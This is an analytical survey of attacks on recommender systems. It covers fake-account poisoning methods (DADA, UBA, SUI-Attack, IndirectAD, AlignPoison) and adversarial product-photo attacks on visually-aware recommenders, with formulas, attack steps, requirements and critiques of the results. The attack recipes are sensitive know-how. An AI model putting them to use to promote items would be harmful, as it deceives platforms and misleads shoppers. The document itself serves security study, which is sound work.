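IndirectAD states that attackers typically need to control more than 1% of a platform's users for a noticeable effect, but it cites no study for the figure, and earlier results vary. Some fit the figure, such as the outputs-only attack on a neural recommender, which had little effect up to a 1% share and a large effect at 3%. But Lam and Riedl's 25 bots had a large effect on the user-based system at a share of 0.3%, though they made up a far higher share of the ratings. The 1% figure may partly reflect habit, since it is a standard budget in recent papers.

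The dilution formula doesn't include the number of users on the site, which is a reason to doubt any fixed percentage. The score of an item with ten ratings could be about as easy to shift on a site with a million users as on one with a thousand. But larger sites usually have larger catalogues, so the item has to outrank more items before anyone sees it.

### Spending accounts on people who are easy to persuade

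Some users are already close to getting the target item on their lists, while others would need many fake accounts to push it there. Li, Di and Chen showed in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2022) that existing planned attacks focus mostly on the second group. They ran three such attacks on the 943-person film dataset with a 1% share of fake accounts, and sorted the genuine users into thirds by how highly the model already ranked the target for them. The third with the lowest rankings had the most influence on how the attacker adjusted the fake profiles, but the hit ratio for these users hardly rose.

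Their method, DADA, reverses the weighting. For a user $u$ who doesn't yet have the target $t$ in their list, the attacker tries to increase

$$-\log\big(1-b\,\hat S_{u,t}\big)$$

where $\hat S_{u,t}$ is the surrogate model's score for that user and item and $b$ is a constant. The slope of this expression is $b/(1-b\hat S_{u,t})$, which grows with the score. If $b\hat S$ is 0.2 for one user and 0.8 for another, the slopes are $1.25b$ and $5b$, so the easier user counts four times as much. Once the target reaches a user's list, that user's term becomes zero and the attacker stops spending effort on them. A separate term favours users whose scores have risen least so far, because fake profiles otherwise tend to serve only the largest group with similar tastes.

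On Gowalla, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users (131 accounts) and WRMF as the site's model, the top-50 hit ratio was 0.52% before the attack (about 68 of 13,149 users), 1.21% with Tang and colleagues' method (about 159) and 1.57% with DADA (about 206). DADA's biggest relative gains are for unpopular items, but these are small in absolute terms. For the least popular fifth of films on MovieLens-1M, its hit ratio was 87.5% higher than the best competing method's, or roughly nine users instead of five.

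DADA needs some of the site's interaction data and a surrogate model. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because open platforms display people's behaviour, whereas the site's model parameters and other users' recommendations are hard to obtain. In their tests, DADA still worked with 0.1% of the interactions, although every attack became weaker when the attacker had less data.

### Working out what each person costs

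Knowing how easy a person is to target doesn't tell an attacker how many fake accounts to use on them. One account may be enough for one person, while another person's recommendations may not change until the third. In *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow the marketing idea of uplift, the change in a customer's behaviour that an offer causes. Here the offer is a number of fake accounts, and the outcome is the probability that the person is recommended the target item.

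Suppose an attacker has four accounts and three people to reach, with these invented probabilities:

| Accounts spent on the person | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An attacker who adds fake accounts one at a time, each where it gains the most, assigns two to Ann and two to Ben and reaches 0.9 people on average. Assigning three to Ann and one to Ben would reach 1.4. Wang and colleagues' method, UBA, finds the best split with dynamic programming, which solves such allocation problems exactly without trying every combination.

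The difficult part is estimating the table. With a surrogate model, the attacker assigns $t$ accounts to every person in the group, trains the surrogate on the result and records who gets the target. After about ten repetitions with different random starting points, the estimate for each person is

$$Y_{u,i}(t)\approx\frac{\text{runs in which } u \text{ got item } i}{\text{all runs}}$$

Without a surrogate, UBA counts three-step paths from the person to the target: from the person to an item they like, to another user who likes it, to the target. If $U_i$ is the set of users who like the target $i$ and $I_u$ is the set of items that $u$ likes, the number of paths is

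$$P_{u,i}=\sum_{v\in U_i}|I_u\cap I_v|$$

Suppose three users like the target item and also like four, two and one of the items Alice likes. Alice then has seven paths to the target, and a fake user who likes the target and ten of her items adds ten more. The attacker converts the number of paths, $P$, into a probability, $\alpha P^{\beta}$, and chooses the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each identical fake user adds the same number of paths, so any diminishing returns in this estimate come from the choice of $\beta$.

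Wang and colleagues injected 100 fake users to reach 50 people who had shown slight interest in the target's category and were hard to persuade. The table shows how many of the 50 got a popular target in their top ten. The site used LightGCN, and the attacker started from Tang and colleagues' method.

| Data | Genuine users | Fake-user share | Original method | Aimed at the 50 | UBA without surrogate | UBA with surrogate |
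|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon games | 3,179 | 3.1% | 14 | 29 | 33 | 36 |
| MovieLens-1M | 5,950 | 1.7% | 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Yelp | 54,632 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

On the first two datasets, most of the gain came from aiming at the group, and deciding how many accounts to assign to each person reached a few more people. On Yelp, aiming alone achieved nothing, and the full method reached five people with 100 accounts. The differences are also less certain than they look. The paper describes its results as averages over five runs, yet every hit ratio in the main comparison is equal to a whole number of people out of 50. Averages over five runs would seldom all be whole numbers of people.

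The same number of fake accounts reached more people when the target group was larger. With 100 accounts and a group of 500, UBA with a surrogate got the target item recommended to 38% of the group, or about 190 people. UBA can assign accounts to at most 100 people here, so at least 90 must have got the item because of accounts assigned to others, or by chance. The estimates don't account for this spillover properly. To estimate the effect of three accounts per person in a group of 50, for example, the simulation injects 150 accounts, more than the whole budget. Wang and colleagues say they leave this interference between people for later work.

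UBA also needs data. The version with a surrogate reached 11 of 50 people with 10% of the interactions and 17 with 80%.

### One well-made account

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) introduced SUI-Attack, which uses only one fake user with up to 50 items. The method first trains a neural network to reproduce ten statistics about genuine users and items, such as the number of ratings and how far they depart from the average. It then generates the same statistics for the fake user, favouring values predicted to change the recommender most. It uses these statistics to choose the fake user's items from a pool made up mainly of items that people who interacted with the target also interacted with, plus some popular ones.

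SUI-Attack requires no knowledge of the recommender, but it does require the ratings of everyone on the site. Huang and Li tested it with seven recommenders on each of three datasets. The datasets had 1,208 to 2,928 users, so one account equaled 0.03% to 0.08% of users. In 16 of the 21 cases, a single account got at least half the top-50 hit ratio that the best competing method got with 50 accounts. On Amazon's tools and home improvement data with an item-based recommender, one account reached 19.4% of users (234 people), and 50 accounts using the same method reached 26.2%, about 80 more people.

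The result for one account seems less surprising given how sparse the data is. That dataset has 28,396 interactions for 8,491 items, or about three per item, and the targets were chosen at random. As the dilution formula would suggest, one fake interaction is a large addition to three genuine ones, but it would hardly matter for a product with a thousand buyers.

Huang and Li also give no hit ratios from before the attack. On the same data with the neural recommender NCF, all six competing methods, including the random attack, reached between 16% and 32% of users with one account. One account with random items seems unlikely to do that, so NCF may already have recommended some of the targets widely. The results for weaker recommenders are a useful check. With WMF, a form of matrix factorisation, SUI-Attack's single account reached 0.7% of users on this data, compared with 8.1% for the best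 attack with 50 accounts.

### Going through an easier item

IndirectAD needs fewer fake accounts because it promotes a second item, called the trigger, along with the target. The trigger may be easy to recommend to a group of users even when the target is far from their tastes. The attacker puts both items in the same fake profiles, so that the recommender learns to associate them and the target benefits from the trigger's promotion.

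The attacker works in four steps:

1. Train a surrogate, here WRMF, on part of the site's data.
2. For each candidate trigger, try one round of adjusting fake profiles to promote it and measure how much the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. Create fake users with random items and add the target and trigger to their profiles.
4. Adjust the profiles by gradient, retraining the surrogate as in other two-level attacks, to reduce

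$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{target}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{trigger}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. Changing it made little difference in one test, where values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave hit ratios between 0.95% and 1.04%. How often the two items appear together seems to matter more. In a test with ten fake users, the hit ratio fell from 0.74% when all of them had both items to 0.40% when only 30% did.

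Testing all 20,679 Amazon books as triggers took about three and a half hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the hit ratio. A public bestseller list could therefore supply the candidates, although the attacker still needs interaction data to choose among them.

The main comparison is with Tang and colleagues' attack, at shares of 0.1% and 0.05%. The researchers created the fake users from half of the data and then trained the site's model on all of it, to imitate an attacker with an old copy of the ratings. They calculated the shares from that half, so the "0.1%" on Amazon Books is ten accounts, or only about 0.05% of all 21,965 users. The group to reach was either a cluster of people with similar histories or a random third of the users. These are the top-20 hit ratios on Amazon Books with WRMF as the site's model:

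| Group to reach | Fake accounts | No attack | Tang and colleagues' method | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Similar users | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Random users | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.40% |
| Random users | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |

Beating zero is a real result for so few accounts, but very few people are involved. The paper's figures for similar users on this dataset are all multiples of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, which suggests that 1.14% means 12 hits and 0.38% means four. If the researchers added up hits over several target items, each item reached even fewer people. For random users, 0.01% of a third of the dataset is less than one person.

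A later experiment in the same paper, using the same dataset and model with random users, raises doubts about the zeros. With ten accounts, Tang and colleagues' method averaged 0.31% (±0.03) and IndirectAD 0.74% (±0.07). With five, they averaged 0.15% (±0.03) and 0.19% (±0.05). IndirectAD's advantage is again clear with ten accounts, but with five it is within the noise.

On MovieLens-1M, a small dataset, a 0.05% share of fake accounts is just one account. With WRMF, that account raised the hit ratio from 5.82% to 6.20%, a gain of 0.38 points. But in the paper's other run without an attack, made for the comparison at 0.1%, the hit ratio was 5.36%. The two clean runs differ by 0.47 points, more than the gain attributed to the account. The gain was also smaller than the difference between clean runs for Mult-VAE, but larger for the item autoencoder, the third recommender. These results don't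 rule out an effect from a single account, but detecting one would take many repeated runs.

The profiles planned on WRMF also worked on both other recommenders. With five fake accounts, Mult-VAE recommended the target to 0.33% of random users, far more than WRMF did.

The paper doesn't compare its method with a segment attack, which also pairs the target with something a group already likes but needs no surrogate model. It does test a simpler way of choosing the trigger, by how much better it ranks with the group than with everyone else. With ten accounts, this reached 0.53%, compared with 1.14% for the full method. Without a segment attack to compare against, it is unclear how much of the gain needs the optimisation.

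### Choosing the context in a generative recommender

Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, work more like a language model than a table of ratings. A generative recommender represents each item by a short code, processes the codes in a user's history in order, and generates the code of the item it predicts will come next. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that work only after a particular item, again called the trigger, appears in a user's history. For instance, a seller might want its metal clamp to be recommended whenever someone has just looked at a popular digital caliper.

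Each fake history consists of a few items (the prefix), then the trigger, then the target. On Amazon's industrial products, random histories ending in the target raised its top-ten hit ratio by 0.1 percentage points when 1% of histories were fake. Putting the trigger just before the target raised it by 43.3 points, measured on histories that end with the trigger.

AlignPoison then tries to choose better prefixes. A fake history with prefix $Q$ is useful if real users often have $Q$ followed by the trigger $I_p$ in their histories. That frequency is

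$$\mu(Q,I_p)=\nu(Q)\,p(I_p\mid Q)$$

where $\nu(Q)$ is how often the prefix occurs and $p(I_p\mid Q)$ is how often the trigger follows it. An outsider can see neither, so the attacker queries the recommender. How often the prefix's items turn up in the recommendations stands in for $\nu$, and how highly the system ranks the trigger after $Q$ stands in for $p$. The attacker multiplies the two scores, after weighting them, and uses the better prefixes more often, without relying on only a few.

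The table shows the rise in the top-ten hit ratio, in percentage points, again counting only histories that end with the trigger:

| Data | Random prefixes, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 0.5% | Random prefixes, 1% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

For industrial and office products, doubling the number of fake histories helped more than choosing the prefixes well. For short videos, AlignPoison did far better than twice as many random histories, and doubling the number of histories it used added nothing.

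These percentages are much larger than IndirectAD's mainly because they cover only the moments when the trigger has just appeared. The most popular trigger in the industrial data accounts for about 5% of all interactions. If the 36.7-point rise applied to it, the target would appear in about two more of every hundred lists. A seller may still value those appearances highly, since the people who see them have just shown interest in a related product.

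AlignPoison works without user histories, but it needs the catalogue, a few bestsellers to use as triggers and a recommender that answers queries with any history the attacker supplies. On the short videos, 100 queries were enough to get within a point of the full search. Zhang and colleagues name the need for this query access as a limitation of their work. On a site that shows recommendations only to account holders, the attacker would have to create the histories with real accounts, which would add to the budget.

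### From thousands of users to millions

IndirectAD's datasets have between 6,040 and 31,971 users, and the researchers warn against reading their results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms. Their attacker also learns from data on the site it attacks or one much like it, and the researchers expect data from an unrelated site to work less well.

Even if the attack scaled perfectly, its reach would be modest. Suppose 500 accounts on a platform of a million users achieved the 0.38% hit ratio from Amazon Books in a group of 100,000 similar users. The target would then appear on the lists of about 380 people, fewer than one per account. UBA reached more people per account, 190 with 100 accounts, but the fake-user share in that test was well above 1%.

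It is still unclear whether the effect depends on the share of fake users or on their number. If the share matters, small datasets make all these methods look more effective than they would be on large platforms, because one account is already 0.08% of 1,208 users. If the number matters, as the dilution formula suggests for items with few ratings, a few accounts could move an obscure item on a platform of any size, though perhaps not far enough up the rankings for users to see it. UBA's results got worse from the smallest dataset to the largest, but the share of fake users, the density of the data and the catalogue size also changed. A better test would take one large dataset, remove genuine users at random to make smaller versions, and run the same attack on each, first with a fixed number of fake accounts and then with a fixed share.

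The data requirement may be harder to meet on a large platform than the account requirement. SUI-Attack assumes access to the full rating table and IndirectAD to half of the users' histories, and either would be hard to crawl from a site with millions of users. Aiolli and colleagues' attackers, who had only crawled data, failed on every dataset with more than 10,000 users, though they used standard attacks rather than planned ones. DADA's results with 0.1% of the interactions are more encouraging for an attacker, but they relied on a random sample, which a crawler would not collect.

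## What does a visual attack need?

A seller who can't run enough fake accounts may still control another input to the recommender, the product photo. Shops with huge catalogues rarely take all the pictures themselves. Cohen and colleagues cite Amazon, where sellers upload photos, and YouTube, where creators upload their video thumbnails.

### Where the photo enters the score

Visually-aware recommenders combine people's feedback with pictures of the items. Later papers regularly attack one such model, *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015). VBPR uses an image network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects in 1.2 million photos, and does not retrain it. The network turns any picture into a list of 4,096 numbers, called a feature vector, that describes what the picture shows.

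A feature vector doesn't show who would like the item. VBPR therefore learns a table of weights, $E$, that condenses the 4,096 numbers into about 20 visual factors, and it learns how much each user cares about each factor. It adds the result to ordinary matrix factorisation:

$$\hat x_{u,i}=\alpha+\beta_u+\beta_i+\gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i+\theta_u^{\top}(E f_i)+\beta'^{\top}f_i$$

The first four terms are the usual average, user adjustment, item adjustment and match between the user's tastes and the item. In the last two, $f_i$ is the feature vector of the item's photo, $\theta_u$ is the user's visual taste, and $\beta'$ represents the looks that users like in general.

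Photos help a recommender most with new items. On Amazon's women's clothing, VBPR, which uses photos, ranked an item the user had chosen above one they hadn't in 78% of comparisons, against 70% for the same kind of model without photos. For items with little feedback, the figures were 68% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

For a single user, the two visual terms combine into $w_u^{\top}f_i$, where $w_u=E^{\top}\theta_u+\beta'$. If the seller replaces the photo and the feature vector changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the score changes by

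$$\Delta s=w_u^{\top}(f_i'-f_i)$$

The seller can't change $w_u$, which the site learned from its users, but can choose the photo. The number of genuine ratings doesn't appear in this formula, so a given change in the feature vector adds as much to the score of a bestseller as to that of an item nobody has bought. Genuine ratings do dilute the effect of fake ones, as the dilution formula describes.

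This holds only if the site has already trained its model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) distinguishes poisoning, where altered photos are present during training and so also affect what the model learns, from evasion, where photos are altered after training. Cohen and colleagues' attack is an evasion attack, so the seller only has to wait for the site to process the new picture, not to retrain its model.

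### Splitting the gradient into a public and a private part

An attacker who can read all the parameters can calculate how the score responds to every pixel. Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack uses this gradient to change the photo in small steps:

$$p^{t+1}=p^{t}+\epsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial p^{t}}\Big)$$

Here $p^t$ is the photo after $t$ steps, $s$ is the item's score for the user under attack and $\epsilon$ is the size of a step. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each colour value, so each step slightly raises or lowers every value. The values run from 0 to 255 and change by at most 1 per step, so 20 steps can change a value by at most 20.

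An outsider can't calculate this gradient. They could try many altered pictures and watch how the result changes, but a photo has so many pixels that even efficient attacks of this kind on image classifiers need tens of thousands of attempts. Cohen and colleagues get round this with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_p s=J^{\top}\,\nabla_f s$$

Here $\nabla_p s$ is the gradient the attacker wants. The table $J$ shows how each number in the feature vector responds to each pixel. It depends only on the image network, and sites often use one that anyone can download, so an attacker with the same network can calculate $J$ exactly. The other factor, $\nabla_f s$, shows how the score responds to the feature vector. It depends on the site's private model, and in VBPR it is $w_u$. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet, an image network whose feature vector has 2,048 numbers, so their attacker has 2,048 unknowns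 to estimate.

Their black-box attacker therefore knows exactly which image network the recommender uses, but not the recommender's type or parameters. If the site had trained its own network, the attacker would have to alter the photo using a surrogate and hope that the alteration also worked on the site's network.

### Estimating the private part

To estimate the unknown factor, the attacker makes slightly altered copies of the photo, calculates each copy's feature vector, uploads the copies in turn and notes the item's score each time. Suppose the feature vector had only two numbers. One copy changes them by +0.2 and +0.1 and raises the score by 0.05. Another changes them by +0.1 and −0.1 and raises the score by 0.04. The only sensitivities that fit both results are 0.3 for the first number and −0.1 for the second, so the attacker should alter the photo to raise the first number and lower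 the second.

An exact answer for 2,048 unknowns requires 2,048 copies. With fewer copies, many answers fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest values. In the small example, the first copy alone would give 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first number has the right sign, so the direction is partly wrong but still useful.

Most sites show a ranking rather than scores. Cohen and colleagues convert the item's rank $r_k$ in a catalogue of $N$ items into a score:

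$$s_k=1-\frac{r_k}{N}$$

If a new copy of the photo moves an item from place 100,000 to place 99,000 in a catalogue of 455,412, this counts as a rise of 0.0022 in its score. This assumes that scores are evenly spread, which probably isn't true of the whole catalogue, but the altered copies differ so little that their scores lie within a narrow range, where an even spread is a fair approximation. The scale doesn't matter because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The researchers also tried assuming a bell curve and using the true spread of the scores, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but this did worse.

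A third attacker sees only the top of the ranking, where a randomly chosen item almost never appears. The attacker adds a helper account with the same history as the target user plus one item similar to the product on sale. The extra item makes the product rank higher for the helper. If the product still isn't in the helper's visible list, the attacker first alters the photo to suit another fake user, whose history contains only the similar item, until it is. The attacker then uses the helper's rankings to estimate the gradient for the target user, correcting for the extra item. Once the product appears in the target user's list, the attacker no longer needs the helper.

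### How much each level of knowledge is worth

Cohen and colleagues compared the four attackers on two Amazon datasets and two recommenders, VBPR and DeepStyle. DeepStyle also uses item categories. For each combination, they chose 100 random user-item pairs. The figures are top-20 hit ratios, so 0.53 means that 53 of the 100 items reached their paired user's top 20.

| Data and recommender | All parameters | Scores | All ranks | Top 1% of ranks |
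|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Electronics, VBPR | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Electronics, DeepStyle | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Reading the model's parameters raised the hit ratio by half or more on Clothing and more than doubled it on Electronics, compared with seeing scores or full ranks. Seeing scores helped hardly more than seeing ranks. The largest gap between those two was five pairs out of 100, which could easily be chance.

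Seeing only the top 1% of the ranking usually made the attack much less effective, but on Electronics with VBPR the attacker with partial ranks did almost twice as well as the attackers with full ranks or scores. The difference, 50 pairs against 27, is too large to attribute to chance. For first place alone, partial ranks (0.47) matched full access to the parameters (0.45). Here too, more knowledge didn't make the attack more effective. The white-box result comes from one step-by-step method that can miss the best attack, so it isn't necessarily the upper bound the paper calls it.

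Cohen and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the early steps of the partial attack, which suit the photo to somebody who owns a similar product, change it in a better direction than the faint signal from an ordinary electronics buyer's ranks. Photos matter little on Electronics, improving VBPR's accuracy by only 2%, compared with 23% on Clothing. But this can't be the full explanation, because it should also apply to DeepStyle on Electronics, where partial ranks did worse than full ones.

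The partial attack also usually put an item either in first place or outside the top 20. On Clothing with VBPR, its hit ratio was 0.23 for the top place, the top ten and the top 20. With full ranks, the hit ratio rose from 0.41 for the top place to 0.53 for the top 20.

Even the least informed attacker in the table sees the top 1% of the ranking, about 4,550 items on Clothing and 2,250 on Electronics, which is far more than most shoppers would scroll through. An attacker who uses full ranks needs to know whether an item is ranked 310,000th or 309,000th. Cohen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who sees only the first few dozen recommendations.

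### Uploads and visible damage

The attacker has to upload each altered copy to the site, so the number of uploads limits the attack, as the number of fake ratings limits a shilling attack. For the results in the table, Cohen and colleagues used 32 copies per step and 20 steps, or 640 uploads for one item and one user. They don't count the time these uploads would take. If the site took an hour to process each new photo and update its rankings, 640 uploads would take almost four weeks.

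The attacker can use fewer uploads if they accept more visible damage to the photo. With 64 copies per step, the attack on full ranks reached a hit ratio of about 0.5 after eight steps, or 512 uploads. With 16 copies per step, the direction of each step was less accurate and the attack needed 15 steps to do equally well, but only 240 uploads. Those 15 steps change the photo almost twice as many times, so a customer or moderator is more likely to notice something wrong.

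The researchers measured the damage with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. It averaged 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.942 after 20 and 0.914 after 30. After 20 steps, an unnatural texture became noticeable on the plain backgrounds typical of product photos, so the researchers limited all their experiments to 20 steps.

Uploading more copies can also make the attack less effective. With 2,048 copies per step, enough for an exact solution, the attack did not raise the hit ratio. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The exact solution fits the quirks of one random set of copies, while a smaller set gives an approximate solution that generalizes better.

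In their remaining experiments, they used 64 copies per step, or 1,280 uploads over 20 steps. They report that the attack then pushed even items that started below place 100,000 to the top for the vast majority of target users. This seems inconsistent with the 0.53 in the table, because nearly four in five random items in the Clothing catalogue start that low. Either doubling the copies per step helped a great deal or the summary overstates the result.

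An attack on VBPR could probably succeed with fewer uploads than these. The method doesn't assume any particular model, so it estimates VBPR's private factor $w_u$ again at every step, even though $w_u$ doesn't change with the photo. An attacker who knew the type of model could therefore save uploads, much as that knowledge helps a shilling attacker do more with few accounts.

### Whose taste the attacker has to know

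The results so far are for attacks on one person whose history the attacker knows. The attacker opens an account, gives it the same history and uses its recommendations to guide the changes to the photo. The average user in the Clothing data has about eight interactions, so copying a history takes little effort if clicks or reviews are enough, but it could require about eight purchases. After 640 uploads, the attacker has a good chance of getting the item onto that one person's list.

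A group of users is easier to learn about. Cohen and colleagues define a segment as everyone who has interacted with a particular item, such as a certain Adidas shoe. The attacker needs one fake user whose history contains only that item, and doesn't need to know who the real buyers are. The researchers picked the item at random from the same category as the product being sold, so a seller who knew the market could probably choose a better one.

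An attacker who knows nothing about any user can pick 200 random items and create 200 fake users with one item each, as a rough sample of all tastes. The first version of this attack altered the photo to suit each fake user in turn. It failed because a change that raised the item for one user lowered it for many others. In VBPR, this happens when the users' vectors $w_u$ point in different directions, so one photo can't suit them all.

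Before each step, the improved version ranks the 200 fake users by how highly the site scores the item for them, then targets the user a quarter of the way down the list. This focuses the attack on people who are fairly easy to persuade, as DADA does with fake profiles.

The attack on a segment did better than the attack on the general population, but both did much worse than the attack on a known individual. The graph comparing the first two only goes up to 25%, even though it includes white-box attackers, whose hit ratio for a known individual was 91%. When only the top 1% of ranks counted, the attack on the general population reached about 1.6% of users. On the Clothing data, that would be about 2,000 people and would take at least 200 accounts and up to 1,280 uploads. This reaches far more people for the effort than an attack on one person does, but the attacker can't choose who they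 are.

### Making the photo resemble a popular product

Other visual attacks need only one upload per item because they use no feedback from the site. *TAaMR* (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020) exploits the image network's ability to recognise categories of objects. The attacker takes a category that the site seldom recommends, such as socks, and alters its photos so slightly that people still see socks but the network classifies them as running shoes, which the site recommends often. The recommender then receives feature vectors that resemble those of a more popular product. In tests on two fashion datasets, two ways of altering the photos both changed the recommendations. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) describes such attacks as pushing or nuking whole categories of products.

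An item whose photo the network classifies as running shoes won't necessarily rank highly, because categories are only a rough guide to users' tastes. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) notes that changing the predicted category doesn't directly change the ranking. In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) instead target the ranking itself, and consider three attackers who know progressively less.

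Their insider can read the recommender's parameters, including every user's visual taste, and alters the photo to raise its total score over all users. Their expert doesn't have this access, but knows the image network and picks a product that sells well, which they call the hook item. The expert alters the photo so that its feature vector moves towards the hook's:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \Phi(X_i+\delta)-\Phi(X_{hook})\rVert_2$$

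Here $X_i$ is the original photo, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels and $\Phi$ is the image network. The third attacker doesn't know the image network either, and puts the hook in the picture. The experiments used composite photos, with the hook as an inset beside the product and a caption such as "match your jeans". The photo stays sharp and shows the product accurately, so it looks like ordinary marketing. Liu and Larson also suggest photographing a model who wears both products, but they didn't test this on a large scale because making the pictures takes too long.

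The attacks differ in what they require:

| Attack | Knows the image network | What the attacker knows of the recommender | What else the attacker knows | Uploads per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAaMR | Yes | Nothing | The most popular category | 1 |
| Insider | Yes | All parameters | Nothing | 1 |
| Expert | Yes | Nothing | A popular product's photo | 1 |
| Composite photo | No | Nothing | A popular product's photo | 1 |
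| Cohen and colleagues, ranks | Yes | The item's rank for a fake user | A user's history or a group's item | Hundreds |

Liu and Larson classify TAaMR as an insider attack because it uses the site's own training data to find the most popular category. That seems too strict, since they allow their expert to find a hook item by watching sales trends or advertising. An outsider could surely use the same methods to find out that running shoes sell better than socks.

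### How the single-upload attacks compare

Liu and Larson tested the attacks on new items with no feedback, using 1,000 from Amazon's menswear and 1,000 from Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where most items are one of a kind. They chose new items partly because a site could stop sellers from changing a photo once people start to buy the item. For each user, an ordinary recommender selected 1,000 candidates, the researchers added the new item, and a visually aware recommender ranked them all.

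They used three visually-aware recommenders. AlexRank compares the new photo with photos of items the user has already chosen, VBPR works as described above, and DVBPR trains its own image network together with the rest of the model. Before any attack, the new items reached the top five for 0.03% to 0.22% of users. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to this figure.

| Data and recommender | Insider | Expert | Composite photo | TAaMR, one step | TAaMR, 20 steps |
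|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menswear, AlexRank | +82.85 | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.10 | +1.00 |
| Menswear, VBPR | +26.61 | +1.33 | +0.10 | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Menswear, DVBPR | +72.01 | +6.36 | +1.71 | +0.70 | −0.05 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | +93.96 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | +7.61 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +1.83 | −0.14 |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | +27.00 | +3.73 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The insider did far better than anyone else, by a much wider margin than white-box shilling attackers have over those who see only the recommendations. One percentage point on the menswear data is about 340 of the 34,244 users, so the expert reached about 450 more people with VBPR, and the insider about 9,100 more. The composite photo did best on DVBPR, where it raised the number of users who saw the item from about 34 to about 620. That is a large gain for a seller who needs only a picture of a pair of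 jeans, but in the other five cases the photo gained at most 0.26 points.

Liu and Larson's conclusion that their attacks pose a greater threat than TAaMR holds for the insider, but the expert's lead depends on DVBPR. They made the TAaMR photos with a public network, AlexNet, and attribute TAaMR's poor results on DVBPR to the difference between AlexNet and DVBPR's own network. The expert appears to have had access to that network, although the site would have trained it privately. On the other two recommenders, the better of the two TAaMR versions beat the expert in three cases out of four. But the better version varied from case to case, so an attacker who couldn't test both might have chosen the wrong one.

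Prediction shift is confusing here too. On Tradesy with VBPR, the insider's photos lowered the average predicted score by 0.79 but raised the share of users with the item in their top five from 0.2% to 7.8%. The drop in the average is odd, since this attacker tries to maximise the total score.

The choice of hook matters as well. The hooks were the products with the most interactions in their datasets, a pair of Levi's 501 jeans for menswear and a grey coat for Tradesy. But the coat seldom made anybody's top five, so moving a photo towards it couldn't gain much. The visual part of the recommender doesn't always favour a popular product, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it does.

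Liu and Larson's insider reached more than a quarter of all menswear users with one VBPR photo, while Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack on the general population stayed below a quarter on their VBPR data. Different settings explain at least part of the gap. Liu and Larson's items competed with about 1,000 others instead of 455,000, and their attack could change each colour value by up to 32 instead of 20. Their insider also knew every user's taste, while Cohen and colleagues' attacker worked from 200 random items. A site that doesn't guarantee new items a place among the candidates would be harder to attack than Liu and Larson's results suggest.

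They also tried smaller changes, on 100 of the menswear items. These are the insider's top-five hit ratios for four limits on how far a colour value could change:

| Recommender | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 | Limit 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | 78.6% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| VBPR | 29.3% | 31.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| DVBPR | 0.5% | 3.9% | 37.1% | 70.4% |

The attack hardly needed visible changes against the two recommenders that use a ready-made image network, but against DVBPR it achieved almost nothing until the changes were large. Liu and Larson say a large change is unnecessary in most cases. That is fair for this attacker, but the expert gained more from larger changes on VBPR too, from 0.08% at the smallest limit to 1.67% at the largest. An attacker who knows less therefore seems to need more visible changes. Liu and Larson argue that platforms are too big for staff to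 check every photo, but a photo that puts buyers off would still lose the seller sales, which the experiments don't measure.

They also found signs that recommenders with fewer factors were easier to attack. A site might choose a small number of factors to save storage, and an outsider usually can't see how many it uses.

### Generated photos and recommenders that also read text

Changing pixels one by one leaves a texture that people can notice, so later work has turned to image generators. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the guided-diffusion attack of 2023. A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in stages. The attack steers these stages so that the new photo's features resemble those of popular items, while a constraint keeps the photo close to the original. Like Liu and Larson's expert, the attacker still needs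 to know what sells, but the result should look more natural. Defenders can also use diffusion models. According to *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025), a site can use one to clean a product photo, then compare the cleaned photo's features with those of the original to detect an attack.

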